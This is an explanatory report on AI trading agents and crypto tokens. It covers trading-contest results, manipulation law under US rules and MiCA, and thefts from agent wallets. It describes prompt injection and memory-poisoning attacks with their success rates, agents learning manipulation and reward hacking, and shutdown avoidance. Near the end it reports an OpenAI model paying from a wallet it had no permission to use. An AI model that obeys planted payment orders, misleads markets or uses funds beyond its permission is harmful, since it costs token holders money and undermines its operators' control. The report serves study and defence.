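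Short trading contests are particularly easy to misread. In *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026), five leading models traded cryptocurrencies and American shares with pretend money for 30 days. Some made more than 5%, but their rankings kept changing during the month. Among the agents with extra research tools, the one that earned the most scored lowest for using them.

Alpha Arena's results are worse. In its first season, in late 2025, four of six models lost money trading crypto, and ChatGPT lost 63%, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*. In a later round with eight models and American technology stocks, the models lost about a third of the money and made a profit in six of 32 results, according to a Bloomberg article that ThinkAdvisor (2026) carried. In that article, the blogger Jim Moran objects that models in these contests lack a hedge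 fund's private research and fast execution and would do better inside one. That is plausible, but an agent trading memecoins for the public also lacks that research and speed.

Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at a hedge fund, raises another objection in the ThinkAdvisor article that is harder to answer. He thinks anyone whose trading agent starts to work will keep quiet about it, so public tests would still show failures long after private successes had begun. This gives some hope to a firm trading its own money but very little to people who buy a publicly advertised agent token.

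The other half of the developers' claim, that human insight fixes the problem, has weaker support. Barton and colleagues found that owners who gave their agents concrete, numerical instructions were in profit 4.2 times as often as the median. But the group that did best was 87 owners who set a few sliders and never wrote to their agents. Owners who write precise instructions may also differ from the rest in other ways. Wang found that agents follow rules reliably. Telling an agent to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets cut its share in stocks by about 30 percentage points and reduced its worst fall in value. A person can therefore make an agent more cautious, but none of these tests shows that human advice makes it beat the market.

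### An immature market or a pyramid

Yu and colleagues interpret their results as signs of an immature market. Anyone can launch an agent, so weak ones appear long before there are standards for judging them. The agents also trade tokens with so little liquidity that their own orders move prices against them. On this view, the losses should shrink as the software, the markets and the rules improve.

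The same researchers say the pattern of gains resembles that in studies of Ponzi and pyramid schemes. Most of the money went to a few early wallets and came from later buyers. They call the comparison "descriptive rather than accusatory", because the platforms don't necessarily promise fixed returns or set out to pay early investors with later investors' money. The distinction is legally fair, since a Ponzi scheme normally involves lying about where the payments come from, but it matters less to late buyers, whose money went to earlier buyers either way.

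Two of the three researchers work at Pantera, a firm that invests in crypto, and the third works at Ava Labs, which develops a blockchain. These ties are a reason to examine the hopeful interpretation more closely, but not to distrust the data, since the published results embarrass their own industry.

That interpretation depends partly on agents learning to trade profitably. If they can't, better infrastructure will produce a transparent, well-run fund that charges fees but does no better than holding SOL. The platforms also have little reason to hurry, because they earn trading fees whether holders gain or lose. And the market has so far grown mainly by adding tokens. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) followed 275 agent tokens as they lost 36.4% of their combined value over 17 months, and counted 979 tokens by the end. Two thirds of those were worth less than $1 million, and the most common kind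 was dormant and showed no sign of being a young project still in development.

"Pyramid" still fits some projects better than others. It fits ai16z at its peak, when almost none of the token's price could have come from the treasury, but it fits kotopia poorly, since its token and treasury peaked at nearly the same value. aixbt at least offers a product that people might want for its own sake.

### Three criteria for an agent fund

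Yu and colleagues propose three criteria for a mature agent fund. The first is verifiable autonomous execution, which means outsiders should be able to tell whether the agent's declared program, a person or some other software started each trade. The researchers suggest using signed records that link each decision to a trade, or sealed hardware like TEE_HEE's.

However, if everyone can see a wallet and predict its next purchase, someone will buy first and sell to it at a higher price. The study cites a proof by Fábrega and colleagues that a shared investment program cannot both be fair to all its investors and avoid losing profits to other traders.

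The second criterion is sustained performance after allowing for risk. A fund should report its results in both rising and falling markets, compare them with holding SOL or ether, and disclose its largest fall in value and how much of its profit is unrealized. It should also report the treasury's results separately from the token's, so that investors don't mistake a rise in the token's price for good trading.

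The third is a clear account of how any profit reaches investors. A fund could use its profits to buy back tokens, or pay its managers only for gains above the fund's previous highest value. It could also let holders exchange tokens for their share of the treasury, which would tie the price most directly to what the agent had earned. At ai16z's peak, that share was worth less than one cent per dollar of tokens.

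## When an agent's promotion is market manipulation

Market manipulation is conduct that misleads traders about an asset's supply, demand or price, or that pushes its price to an artificial level. Late buyers of agent tokens often lost money to earlier ones, but those losses alone don't mean anyone cheated them. Companies advertise and investors praise what they own, both hoping that other people will buy. Whether an agent's endorsement is manipulation depends on what it led readers to believe, who stood to profit and, under some laws, what the operator knew.

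### How manipulation differs from promotion

An artificial price is a poor test of manipulation for memecoins. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, the computer scientist David Byrd defines manipulation as practices intended to distort a price temporarily, regardless of the asset's actual supply, demand or fundamental value. A memecoin has no earnings to value it by, so a regulator can't prove that its price is artificial by comparing it with what the token is worth. Looking for deception is more practical, meaning that someone created a false impression that led others to trade.

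Open advertising isn't deceptive in this sense. An operator who writes "buy my agent's token" is biased, but readers can see why. The same operator would be manipulating the market if they falsely claimed that a large exchange had listed the token, or traded it between their own wallets to make it look popular.

An honest opinion is also lawful, even if it turns out to be bad. Truth Terminal's praise of GOAT as a funny meme was a matter of taste. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker hides a reason for giving it, and undisclosed payment is the usual example. American law bans hidden payments for promoting a security. In 2022 Kim Kardashian paid $1.26 million to settle charges that she had not disclosed a $250,000 fee for an Instagram post about the EthereumMax token. A paid promoter may never own the token and may write only accurate things about it.

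In a pump and dump, the promoter buys a token, promotes it and then sells to the followers who bought after the promotion. In the earlier example of a liquidity pool with 1,000 SOL and 10 million tokens, suppose the promoter spends 100 SOL and praises the token, and followers then spend 200 SOL. If the promoter sells first, they get about 137 SOL, and the followers get back only about 163 SOL when they sell. The promoter gains about 37 SOL and the followers lose the same amount, as with Ana and Ben.

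In a classic pump-and-dump, a promoter makes false or exaggerated claims about an asset, then sells it after the price rises. A promoter can also profit without such claims by recommending an asset while hiding a plan to sell once the recommendation raises demand, which lawyers call scalping. The deception is about the promoter's plans, so checking an agent's statements about a token won't reveal it.

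### American law

Two federal agencies police fraud in American financial markets. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces Rule 10b-5, which bans deception in connection with buying or selling a security, such as a share. The Supreme Court decided in 1976 that breaking the rule requires an intent to deceive, though lower courts also accept recklessness. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces a similar rule for commodities, Rule 180.1, which covers anyone who "intentionally or recklessly" uses a deceptive scheme or makes a misleading statement in connection with a futures contract, a swap or an ordinary sale of a commodity. A companion rule against price manipulation generally requires proof that someone intended to create an artificial price, which is hard to show for a memecoin.

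In their February 2025 *Staff Statement on Meme Coins*, SEC staff placed most memecoins outside the agency's jurisdiction. They applied the Supreme Court's 1946 Howey test, under which a deal is a security if people invest money in a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the efforts of others. The staff reasoned that memecoin buyers do not pool their money for someone to invest, and that the price depends on speculation and mood. They concluded that "neither meme coin purchasers nor holders are protected" by federal securities law, though other federal and state fraud laws might still apply.

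The staff said in a footnote that they did not think buyers could reasonably expect profits from a promoter's efforts if those efforts consist mainly of hyping the coin on social media and getting it listed on trading platforms. An agent that only praises a memecoin is therefore unlikely to turn it into a security, however much its posts move the price.

The staff's view had no legal force, but in March 2026 the SEC and CFTC went further with *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026). This is the SEC's own interpretation of the law, which it will follow when deciding whether to bring a case, although Howey still binds the courts. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Application of Federal Securities Laws* (2026), a law firm's summary, places memecoins among "digital collectibles", alongside tokens linked to artwork and items in games.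 The release replaced the staff statement, according to The Defiant, but the result for an ordinary memecoin is the same.

The CFTC added that some tokens that are not securities could be commodities. If a memecoin is a commodity, Rule 180.1 covers deceptive posts about it. The agency had already used the rule in 2021 to sue John McAfee, the antivirus entrepreneur, and an associate. It alleged that they had secretly bought tokens, recommended them to McAfee's large Twitter following and sold as the prices rose. McAfee died that year, and the associate later agreed to pay about $290,000. The CFTC could bring a similar case against an operator who used an agent's account in the same way.

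Agent funds are more likely than memecoins to involve securities. The staff's reasoning depended on memecoin buyers not pooling their money for someone else to invest, but ai16z raised a treasury through a token sale and advertised an agent that would invest it. Buyers might argue that they relied on the efforts of the people who built and ran that agent. If a court agreed, Rule 10b-5 would cover misleading statements about the fund, including any made by the agent. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it is still unclear when a token that is not itself a security becomes tied to an investment contract and how long it stays tied to one. This would matter to buyers if a project sold its token on promises that it later abandoned.

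Congress has not settled who should supervise these markets. The stablecoin law it passed in 2025 doesn't regulate memecoins. The Clarity Act, a much broader bill, would divide oversight between the SEC and the CFTC and give the CFTC most of it. The House passed a version in 2025, but the bill failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026 (NPR, *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate*, 2026), by 49 to 50 (EconoTimes, *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules*, 2026). It was still pending in mid-November, when Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026) discussed its chances before January.

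In *SEC Staff Clarifies That Meme Coins Are Not Securities*, the lawyers Cieplak, Fallon and colleagues (2025) called the oversight of memecoins an open question. The answer still depends largely on how far the CFTC chooses to use its fraud rule. The class action over ai16z, which ended without a ruling, concerned what people had told investors about the fund, so it did not test that rule on an agent's posts.

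### European law

The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) has rules written for tokens. Its Title VI has applied only since 30 December 2024, so it does not cover the earlier GOAT endorsement. *Crypto-Asset Market Abuse under EU MiCA* (2024) explains that MiCA covers tokens that are not financial instruments, while financial instruments, such as shares, fall under an older law. MiCA's drafters borrowed from that law but left parts out because many crypto companies are small.

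Under Article 86, the rules cover any token that an EU trading platform has admitted or been asked to admit. They apply to what anyone does with such a token, on or off a trading platform and inside or outside the EU. The law firm Mamo TCV concludes that they also cover manipulation through a decentralised exchange, provided the token also trades on an EU platform. The rules normally don't cover a token that exists only on a launchpad's bonding curve, and most of the tokens people made in Truth Terminal's honour probably never traded anywhere else.

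Article 91, in the official text on EUR-Lex, bans several kinds of manipulation. It prohibits any behaviour likely to give misleading signals about a token's supply, demand or price, unless the person had legitimate reasons. It also prohibits using a "fictitious device or any other form of deception or contrivance" that is likely to affect the price. Spreading false or misleading information, including rumours, is banned if the person "knew, or ought to have known" it was false or misleading, so a careless person can break this rule without intending to deceive anyone.

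A further provision, Article 91(3)(c), fits promotional agents closely. It treats voicing an opinion about a token as manipulation if four things are true:

- The person has occasional or regular access to the media, which includes social media.
- They had already taken a position in the token.
- They later profit from the opinion's effect on the price.
- They did not disclose the conflict of interest "in a proper and effective way" at the same time as the opinion.

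A post can break this rule even if the opinion in it is true and sincere. An operator can comply by disclosing their holdings, for example by having the software add "this account's operator owns this token" to every relevant post. A link to a public wallet probably isn't enough, since few readers would look up the address and the operator may hold tokens elsewhere.

### Four cases

Suppose a stranger gives an agent some tokens and the agent then praises them. If the operator agreed to the praise in return, the gift is a hidden payment. If there was no agreement, as with most of the coins people sent to Truth Terminal, the post may be a sincere joke, and the giver is most likely to profit because they usually keep a much larger share of the supply. Article 91(3)(c) might still apply to the operator, but it is unclear whether someone who receives an unrequested gift has "taken" a position,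 or whether a rise in paper value counts as profit before anyone sells. Disclosing the gift in the post would make both questions irrelevant. In the United States, silence about a holding is generally unlawful only if it makes something in the post misleading, such as a claim to be a neutral observer.

An operator might instead tell an agent to increase the value of its holdings. A fund manager could pursue this ordinary investment goal by choosing better assets, but an agent that holds memecoins and can post could more easily get other people to buy them. The instruction makes it hard for the operator to claim that any effect on the price was accidental, but it doesn't prove manipulation, since everyone who advertises a token wants its price to rise. If the agent invents a partnership with a large company, the dispute will be about whether the operator should have expected it to lie.

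An agent instructed only to gain followers may also end up promoting tokens. If posts about tokens attract the most replies, the agent will probably write more of them, and an exciting rumour will attract more than a dull correction. Article 91(3)(c) doesn't apply if neither the agent nor the operator owns the token. The EU's ban on spreading false information could still apply, because it doesn't require the person to profit. An American regulator could allege recklessness, but would struggle to explain why an operator with nothing to gain would deceive anyone. Some operators can profit without owning any tokens, such as creators on Virtuals who earn a fee on every trade in their agent's token.

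The easiest case to judge is an operator who trades ahead of an agent's posts. The operator sees a draft praising a small token, buys some, lets the post go out and sells to the agent's followers. This is scalping even if the model wrote the post independently, because a person knew it was coming and exploited it. The operator could argue that Article 91(3)(c) doesn't apply because the agent voiced the opinion, but hiding trades behind a supposedly independent AI looks very much like a "contrivance".

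Trading ahead of an agent's post could also be insider dealing under MiCA. Article 87 defines inside information as precise, unpublished information about a token that would likely affect its price significantly. News that a widely followed agent is about to endorse a small token could meet that definition. Article 89 would then bar an employee who saw the draft from trading on it. It is less certain whether an operator's own plan to publish a post counts as inside information. In either case, investigators would have to connect the buying wallet to a person.

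### Do agents learn to manipulate without being told?

An operator who tells an agent to gain followers or make money may sincerely expect it not to mislead anyone. Experiments can show how reasonable that expectation is.

*Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) gave an early warning. In a simulation, a language model repeatedly rewrote its social media posts to get more engagement, with its earlier posts included in its input. The posts became more engaging but also more toxic, though nobody had asked for that. The researchers did not retrain the model, so feedback in its input was enough to cause the change. The models tested are now old and the test didn't involve a market, but it closely resembles the case of the agent that only seeks followers.

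In Byrd's 2025 market simulation, one trading program could post to another's feed. About every 30 seconds, the first program's neural network chose two numbers, one for how many shares to buy or sell and one for how positive or negative its next post should sound. A small version of Meta's Llama model then wrote the post in that tone. The other program, the follower, read a sample of posts about once a minute and traded on their overall mood. The network's reward was the percentage change in its wealth. Byrd gave it no other direction and no information about what either number did. He ran everything offline, using recorded Nasdaq orders for nine securities over five days, to avoid accidentally committing securities fraud.

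The table shows average results across the nine securities, calculated from the published figures for each.

| Setting | Learning agent | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Each trades without the other | +$518 | +$11 |
| Both trade; the agent doesn't post | +$533 | −$17 |
| Both trade; the agent posts | +$803 | −$20 |

The ability to post raised the agent's profit by about 50%, and profits rose for seven of the nine securities. Byrd presents this as evidence that the agent learned to profit from its posts.

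The figures support that conclusion less firmly than the headline suggests. The follower lost only about $2.50 more when the agent could post, so very little of the agent's extra $270 came directly from the follower. Most of the follower's losses appeared as soon as the two programs traded in the same market, before the agent posted anything. Results also varied greatly between trials. If the 180 trials in each setting were independent, the $270 gain would have a standard error of roughly $200, so chance could plausibly explain it. Both settings used the same stocks and days, so matching trials by stock and day might give a more precise comparison.

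The agent was also tested on the same hour of trading that it had learned from, so it could exploit patterns that would not recur. When it traded alone in a later half-hour, its average profit was only about $20. A separate network chose the tone and the language model, Llama, wrote posts to match, so Llama itself never decided to mislead anyone. Even so, some of the posts accused other traders of running a pump and dump.

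Programs can learn to manipulate a market without posting on social media. *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets* (2026) describes a neural network trading in a simulated market whose other traders tended to follow one another. Over 2,000 simulated days, the network repeated a cycle about nine times. It bought heavily for around 26 days, bought and sold at the same time for 38, sold quietly for 130, and then let the price settle for 28. It made money in all 20 test runs, with an average return of 37.7%.

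That return is only roughly 4% a year, because 2,000 trading days is about eight years. More importantly, removing the effect of the simultaneous buying and selling on the price slightly increased the profit, so the network profited mainly by exploiting traders' herding. Memecoin traders herd too, but the simulation used rules modelled on the Chinese stock market and gave the network years to trade, while most memecoins fail within days.

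*Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) simulates a setting closer to the memecoin market, in which agents could launch tokens, send messages and trade. The agents launched, promoted and sold tokens, but the experimenters had assigned them roles and built a structure that encouraged this pattern. The study shows that such agents can carry out a pump and dump, but not that they would start one unprompted.

Together, these experiments make it foreseeable that a program rewarded for profit or attention will find misleading ways to get it. They don't show how often language-model agents do this on real markets, or whether a well-trained model would do it when given an ordinary instruction to make money.

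### The intent problem

Some writers worry that an agent could manipulate a market without anyone being legally responsible. The argument runs as follows:

1. Liability for manipulation requires intent or recklessness.
2. A program is not a person in law, so legally it can have neither.
3. The operator may not have foreseen the post.
4. Therefore nobody is liable.

The claim about intent is largely true of the American fraud rules but only partly true in Europe. Under MiCA, an operator who spreads false information can be liable if they should have known it was false, and the rule on undisclosed positions doesn't mention knowledge. Even if the operator argued that the agent spread the information, a regulator would have good grounds to treat the operator as the person behind the post, because they set up the account, gave the agent access to it and can turn the agent off.

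The claim about programs is correct at present, though proposals for legal personhood could change it. It matters less than it seems to, because someone directing the program may have the necessary intent. The operator who trades ahead has it, and so does a stranger who uses prompt injection to make an agent announce a false listing.

*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) considers an attack in which someone publishes one fabricated post and many similar trading agents act on it. Each agent places a genuine order for its own account, so the trades look less like manipulation than trades by a group of agents under one controller. The attacker has still lied and had a motive, but the difficulty is finding them. It is uncertain how far such an attack would move a market, because the test did not model how the agents' own orders affect prices.

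An operator can be reckless about a kind of false post without foreseeing the particular one, and hardly any operator can predict an agent's exact words. American courts generally describe recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care, where the person knew of the danger of misleading others or the danger was so obvious that they must have known. An operator who tells an agent to raise the value of its tokens, sees it invent a partnership and leaves it running could well be reckless about the next invention. An operator who had tested the agent, banned claims about listings and partnerships, and stopped it after the first false post would have a strong defence.

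This standard may give operators a reason to supervise their agents less. An operator who approves every post, as Ayrey did, knows what each one says and so has less of an excuse than one who never looks. Courts can limit the problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but they would first need evidence that the operator suspected something and chose not to check.

Another reply is that people are responsible for their tools. In 2015 an American jury convicted Michael Coscia, a futures trader, of spoofing, which means creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders that one intends to cancel. Software had placed the orders, and its programmer testified about what Coscia had asked for. The program's design revealed Coscia's intent, so the case did not depend on the program having any.

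This works less well for behaviour that a program learned. Byrd notes that in his 2022 work, a learning agent discovered spoofing by accident because it was the most profitable strategy. Nobody had asked a programmer to build it, so no programmer could tell a jury about such a request. A court could still find the operator negligent for releasing a dangerous tool, but negligence isn't fraud, and American courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses caused by carelessness.

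Regulators can also put duties on the companies that handle the trades, without having to establish what anyone intended. Under Article 92 of MiCA, anyone who professionally arranges or executes token transactions must have systems to detect market abuse and must report reasonable suspicions without delay. Authorities can then suspend trading in a token or stop its marketing for up to 30 working days at a time. As a last resort, they can have online content removed. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2025), has issued guidelines for national supervisors that take account of how heavily crypto trading relies on social media.

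Such duties work only for activity the companies can see. MiCA doesn't regulate fully decentralised services with no intermediary, and much memecoin trading takes place through smart contracts. A trading platform sees orders, but the deception happens on X. In *Your Agent Says Yes*, a filter that screened transactions intervened most strongly on likely pump and dumps, but it allowed most of the events the researchers had categorised. It never examined the agents' messages. The researchers could see the pattern only after they linked the messages to the trades and to what each account held afterwards.

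The argument that nobody is liable therefore holds only in a fairly narrow set of cases, where the operator took reasonable care and had no hidden stake, and the agent made the false claim without an outsider planting it. Then probably no one would be liable under American fraud law, and possibly no one under European law, even though buyers lost money.

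## Errors and thefts at agents that hold money

An agent that reads public posts takes in text from anyone with an account, so an outsider who can plant a false claim in its input can also plant a request for money. If the agent can make payments, such a request may trigger one that normally can't be reversed.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the operator's instructions, the wallet balance and a stranger's reply together as text, and has to determine which parts to obey. An attacker can plant instructions in a message to the agent or in a web page that the agent opens during another task. Mascellino (July 2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send crypto payments.

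*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Princeton University, shows that an attacker may only need to ask an agent for money. The researchers gave an ElizaOS agent an X account and an Ethereum wallet, and told it to engage with replies. When one reply asked it to send 0.001 ether to another address, the agent complied, first on a test network and then with real money. ElizaOS kept the private key away from the model, but this did not prevent the transfer.

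### The Grok and aixbt thefts

In May 2026 an attacker used prompt injection on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI that answers people on X. A service called Bankr had automatically created a wallet for Grok's account. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, nobody at xAI managed the wallet, and Grok's X account was the only way to control it. The attacker sent the wallet a unique token that unlocked its transfer tools, then posted a coded message. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) identifies the code as Morse and puts the loss at 3 billion DRB tokens, then worth $150,000 to $200,000. Bankr says about 80% of the money has come back.

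The attacker never obtained a private key. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* argues that a model can do ordinary work while the system around it gives its output too much authority. Decoding Morse is normally harmless for a chatbot, but it became dangerous here because Bankr's bot treated a public post as an order to pay.

The aixbt theft of 18 March 2025 is harder to classify because accounts of it conflict. The agent's wallet lost about 55 ether, worth roughly $100,000. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) reported that the attacker appeared to have used a series of social media posts to coax the agent into paying, and Marino and Juels also describe an injected command. The operator, known as rxbt, denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. According to rxbt's statement, reproduced in Digital Money Box's *Hacker Exploits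 AI Crypto Bot AIXBT, Steals 55 ETH*, a hacker "accessed a secure dashboard" at 2 a.m. UTC and queued two malicious replies, which led to the payment.

The right fix depends on which explanation is true. If the attacker fooled the model with public posts, anyone on X could try again, and the operator would need a model or filter that resists such tricks. If the attacker broke into the control panel, the operator would need better log-in security. In that case, the money might have been lost even if nobody could fool the model, so the theft would be poor evidence of how easily language models can be fooled.

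The operator's version is more likely, because it gives a time and a method and comes from someone who could see the system's records. But rxbt had a commercial reason to defend the AI, since aixbt sells access to its analysis, and The Block noted that nobody had yet published a detailed technical explanation. The versions also overlap, since the operator said the intruder queued replies. A reply from aixbt's account therefore seems to have worked as a payment order, much as Grok's did.

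### The Lobstar Wilde accident

An agent can also lose money without any attack. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an engineer at OpenAI, gave an OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde an X account and $50,000 worth of SOL, with the goal of turning it into $1 million. Strangers launched a memecoin called LOBSTAR in the agent's honour and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR for people who begged in its replies, and mocked them as it paid.

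On Sunday 22 February a user called "treasure David" asked for 4 SOL, about $320, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him its entire holding, about 53 million LOBSTAR. Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile to X sad story*, reports that the transaction showed a value of $441,788. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000. That was about 9% of the paper value, probably because such a large sale pushed the price down.

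The LOBSTAR token rose 32% in the 24 hours around the accident. Godbole puts its market capitalisation after the rise at just over $11 million. A later retelling attributes the rise to SOL, but SOL's market capitalisation was in the tens of billions of dollars, far too large for a mistaken tip to raise it by a third.

Pash explained the cause in a newsletter post (pashpashpash, *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*). That morning the agent had produced a tool name longer than the 200 characters the model's provider allowed, and the provider then rejected every further request in that conversation. Before OpenClaw shortens a long conversation, it normally prompts the agent to save important facts to a file, but this agent had crashed before then. Pash had to start a new conversation and told the agent to catch up by reading the old ones.

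The agent relearned that it tipped beggars, but not that it already owned 52 million tokens. It bought about $300 worth more, checked its balance, and mistook the whole balance for the new purchase. At that day's price, $320 would have bought about 38,000 tokens, so the transfer was nearly 1,400 times too large. A simple program could have caught the error by comparing the balances before and after the purchase.

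Some X users suspected a publicity stunt. Pash's agent profited from the attention because it received a fee on trades in LOBSTAR, and its wallet reportedly held over $300,000 by the end of the weekend. But a mistake would have attracted the same attention, and the technical explanation is detailed and plausible. The title of Pash's post exaggerates the loss, since the tokens were a gift and the agent could not have sold them quickly for close to $450,000.

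### False memories

Lobstar Wilde went wrong because its memory was missing a fact, and an attacker can cause similar trouble by adding a false record to an agent's memory. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so many agents store past conversations and retrieve parts of them later. If a stranger's message contains a fake record of an earlier instruction, the software may store it, and the model may later treat it as something the agent's owner said.

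Patlan and colleagues found that ElizaOS kept a single history for all of an agent's users and platforms. They sent an agent a message on Discord, a chat service, that contained a fabricated history and ended with a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered the question and stored the rest. When a different user later asked the agent on X to make a transfer, it sent the money to the attacker's address instead. The test used a network whose coins have no value.

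The researchers had already found that they could stop their simple attack on X by labelling outside text as data and telling the model not to obey it. This defence failed when the agent's history showed that its owner had recently made a real transfer, because the attacker's request then looked like another of the owner's transfers.

They next tested four models on simulated crypto tasks. The table shows the trading-task results for two of the models: how many of about 390 attacks of each kind succeeded, and how many of 78 tasks the model completed when nobody attacked it.

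| Model and instructions | Prompt injections that worked | False memories that worked | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ordinary instructions | 75% | 96% | 87% |
| GPT-4o, warned about attacks | 22% | 74% | 91% |
| GPT-4o, told to confirm payments | 4% | 44% | 14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ordinary instructions | 0.8% | 74% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, warned about attacks | 0.3% | 57% | 94% |
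| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, told to confirm payments | 0.2% | 36% | 78% |

The stronger model resisted nearly all the prompt injections but still acted on many of the false memories. Telling GPT-4o to confirm payments made it much safer, but it then finished few tasks, presumably because nobody answered when it stopped to ask for confirmation.

The gap between the two kinds of attack may be smaller in practice. The researchers put the false memories directly into the model's input, so their figures apply only if an attacker has already got them stored. Their prompt injections also used wording that other researchers had published, which newer models may have learned to recognise.

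Extra training worked better than warnings. Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on 2,199 blockchain requests with false memories added and on 3,000 ordinary requests. Successful false-memory attacks fell from 103 of 121 (85.1%) to 2 (1.7%), and the model remained useful. But the test used simple one-step tasks and attacks much like those in the training data, and nobody tried to design new attacks against the retrained model.

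### Newer models and defences

Tests on 2026 models show that better models have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested 169 prompt injections on OpenClaw agents with working email and chat accounts and a real Solana wallet holding a small balance. Some injections aimed to steal from the wallet, and others to leak private information or run unsafe code. Between 10.7% and 29.6% succeeded, depending on which of five models ran the agent. The models included GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, and newer ones have appeared since.

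Messages from strangers in group chats worked against every model. There were only 15 such attacks, but they must account for most of the successes against the most resistant model, because only 18 attacks (10.7%) succeeded against it. Of the channels tested, group chats are also the most similar to public replies on X. The agent's software may be part of the cause, since it can pass a group message to the model in the same form as an instruction from the owner.

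Zhao and colleagues also tested a two-part defence. A filter screens what the model reads, and a separate program checks each action before it happens and allows it, blocks it or asks a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the defence stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded and interrupted only 1% of 899 actions in ordinary work. The separate program is promising because it can stop a payment even after an attacker has fooled the model. But the researchers warn that they tailored the defence to their own test.

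False memories remain harder to remove. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted a single piece of text in material an agent read, then followed its effects over later tasks. They tested five memory systems with recent models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, and poisoned all five, though some were harder to poison than others. Tailoring the text to the memory system raised the attacks' success by about 2% to 31%.

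According to the same study, deleting the planted text may not be enough. If an agent acts on a false memory and pays the wrong address, the software may store a record of that payment. The agent can later retrieve this record and treat it as evidence that paying the address is normal, even if someone has deleted the original text.

Screening memories before the software stores them helps mainly with text that is obviously harmful. *MemPoison* (2026) also tested entries that do harm only when the agent retrieves them together, or when a particular trigger appears later. It found that no single type of defence dealt with every stage of such attacks. Sealed hardware can stop a compromised host computer from altering an agent's memory, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). It cannot by itself stop the agent's own software from storing a lie that arrives in a public message.

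### Losses outside the wallet

A theft from a private payment assistant hurts its owner, but a theft from an agent with a public token can also hurt people who never gave the agent any money. rxbt said that the aixbt theft had "no impact on us", but aixbt's token fell by more than 21% that day, to about $0.094. With a billion tokens in existence, its market capitalisation fell by about $25 million, roughly 250 times what the thief took. Other news may have contributed to the fall, and the $25 million is a paper loss, but anyone who had to sell that day lost money through a security failure they had no control over.

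Holders can gain from an agent's mistake, as LOBSTAR's rise shows. Mistakes can be good publicity, so the operator of a memecoin agent may have less reason to prevent them than a bank would.

An attacker could also use a hijacked agent to promote a token in a pump and dump. Hackers have already used Ayrey's personal X account to advertise a memecoin. The agent's own wallet might lose nothing, so a limit on its spending would not help. A list of approved payment addresses, one of the safeguards that Patlan and colleagues discuss, would not help either. They cite a demonstration in which attackers altered agents' character files to promote "rug pulls", tokens whose creators take the buyers' money and abandon the project.

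Software can recognise an unauthorised payment more easily than an unauthorised endorsement, because it can check the amount and the recipient before approving a payment. A post praising a token looks much the same whether the model wrote it freely, an attacker planted the idea or traders talked the agent into it. The early GOAT buyers coaxed Truth Terminal without breaking into anything. An operator can't simply tell an agent to ignore what strangers write about tokens if the agent's job is to discuss tokens with them.

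An attacker may be able to exploit an agent without planting an instruction. Patlan and colleagues describe how an attacker could create many fake accounts that praise a token, so that an agent that trades on public sentiment buys it at an inflated price. A filter for hidden commands would not catch these posts, because they contain none. If the agent then told its followers about the purchase, some might buy too, and the attacker could sell to them as well as to the agent.

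## Agents that fund themselves and are hard to stop

An agent that keeps its money could turn out to be more dangerous than one that loses it. Several researchers have warned that such an agent might escape its operator's control:

1. An agent can get money by attracting attention.
2. Money buys computing power and human help.
3. Crypto needs no bank that could refuse the agent's business.
4. So an agent with harmful aims, or a copy that a malicious operator runs, could keep going after its original operator wants it stopped.

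An operator can stop an agent as long as they control the machine it runs on, however much money the agent has. Ayrey could stop Truth Terminal because he ran the program, and he could have stopped it just as easily if its tokens had been worth ten times as much. A few agents have made a lot of money from attention, but there is much less evidence that an agent could move itself to a machine its operator doesn't control.

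### Money as a means to other goals

An agent may seek money even if nobody told it to, because money helps with almost any task. Researchers call such a goal instrumental. Many different final goals lead to the same few instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. This is called instrumental convergence. Marino and Juels expect crypto to become a common instrumental goal for agents because it gives them a quick way to buy goods and services.

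*A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports a small example from OpenAI on 26 June 2026. An internal research model was working on a crypto trading app and needed to pay fees on Sepolia, a version of Ethereum for testing software. When it failed to get free test tokens, it paid from a wallet it had no permission to use. This shows a model using someone else's money to get around an obstacle, but it is far from saving up money to resist a shutdown. The tokens had little real value, and the model took them to finish an assigned task.

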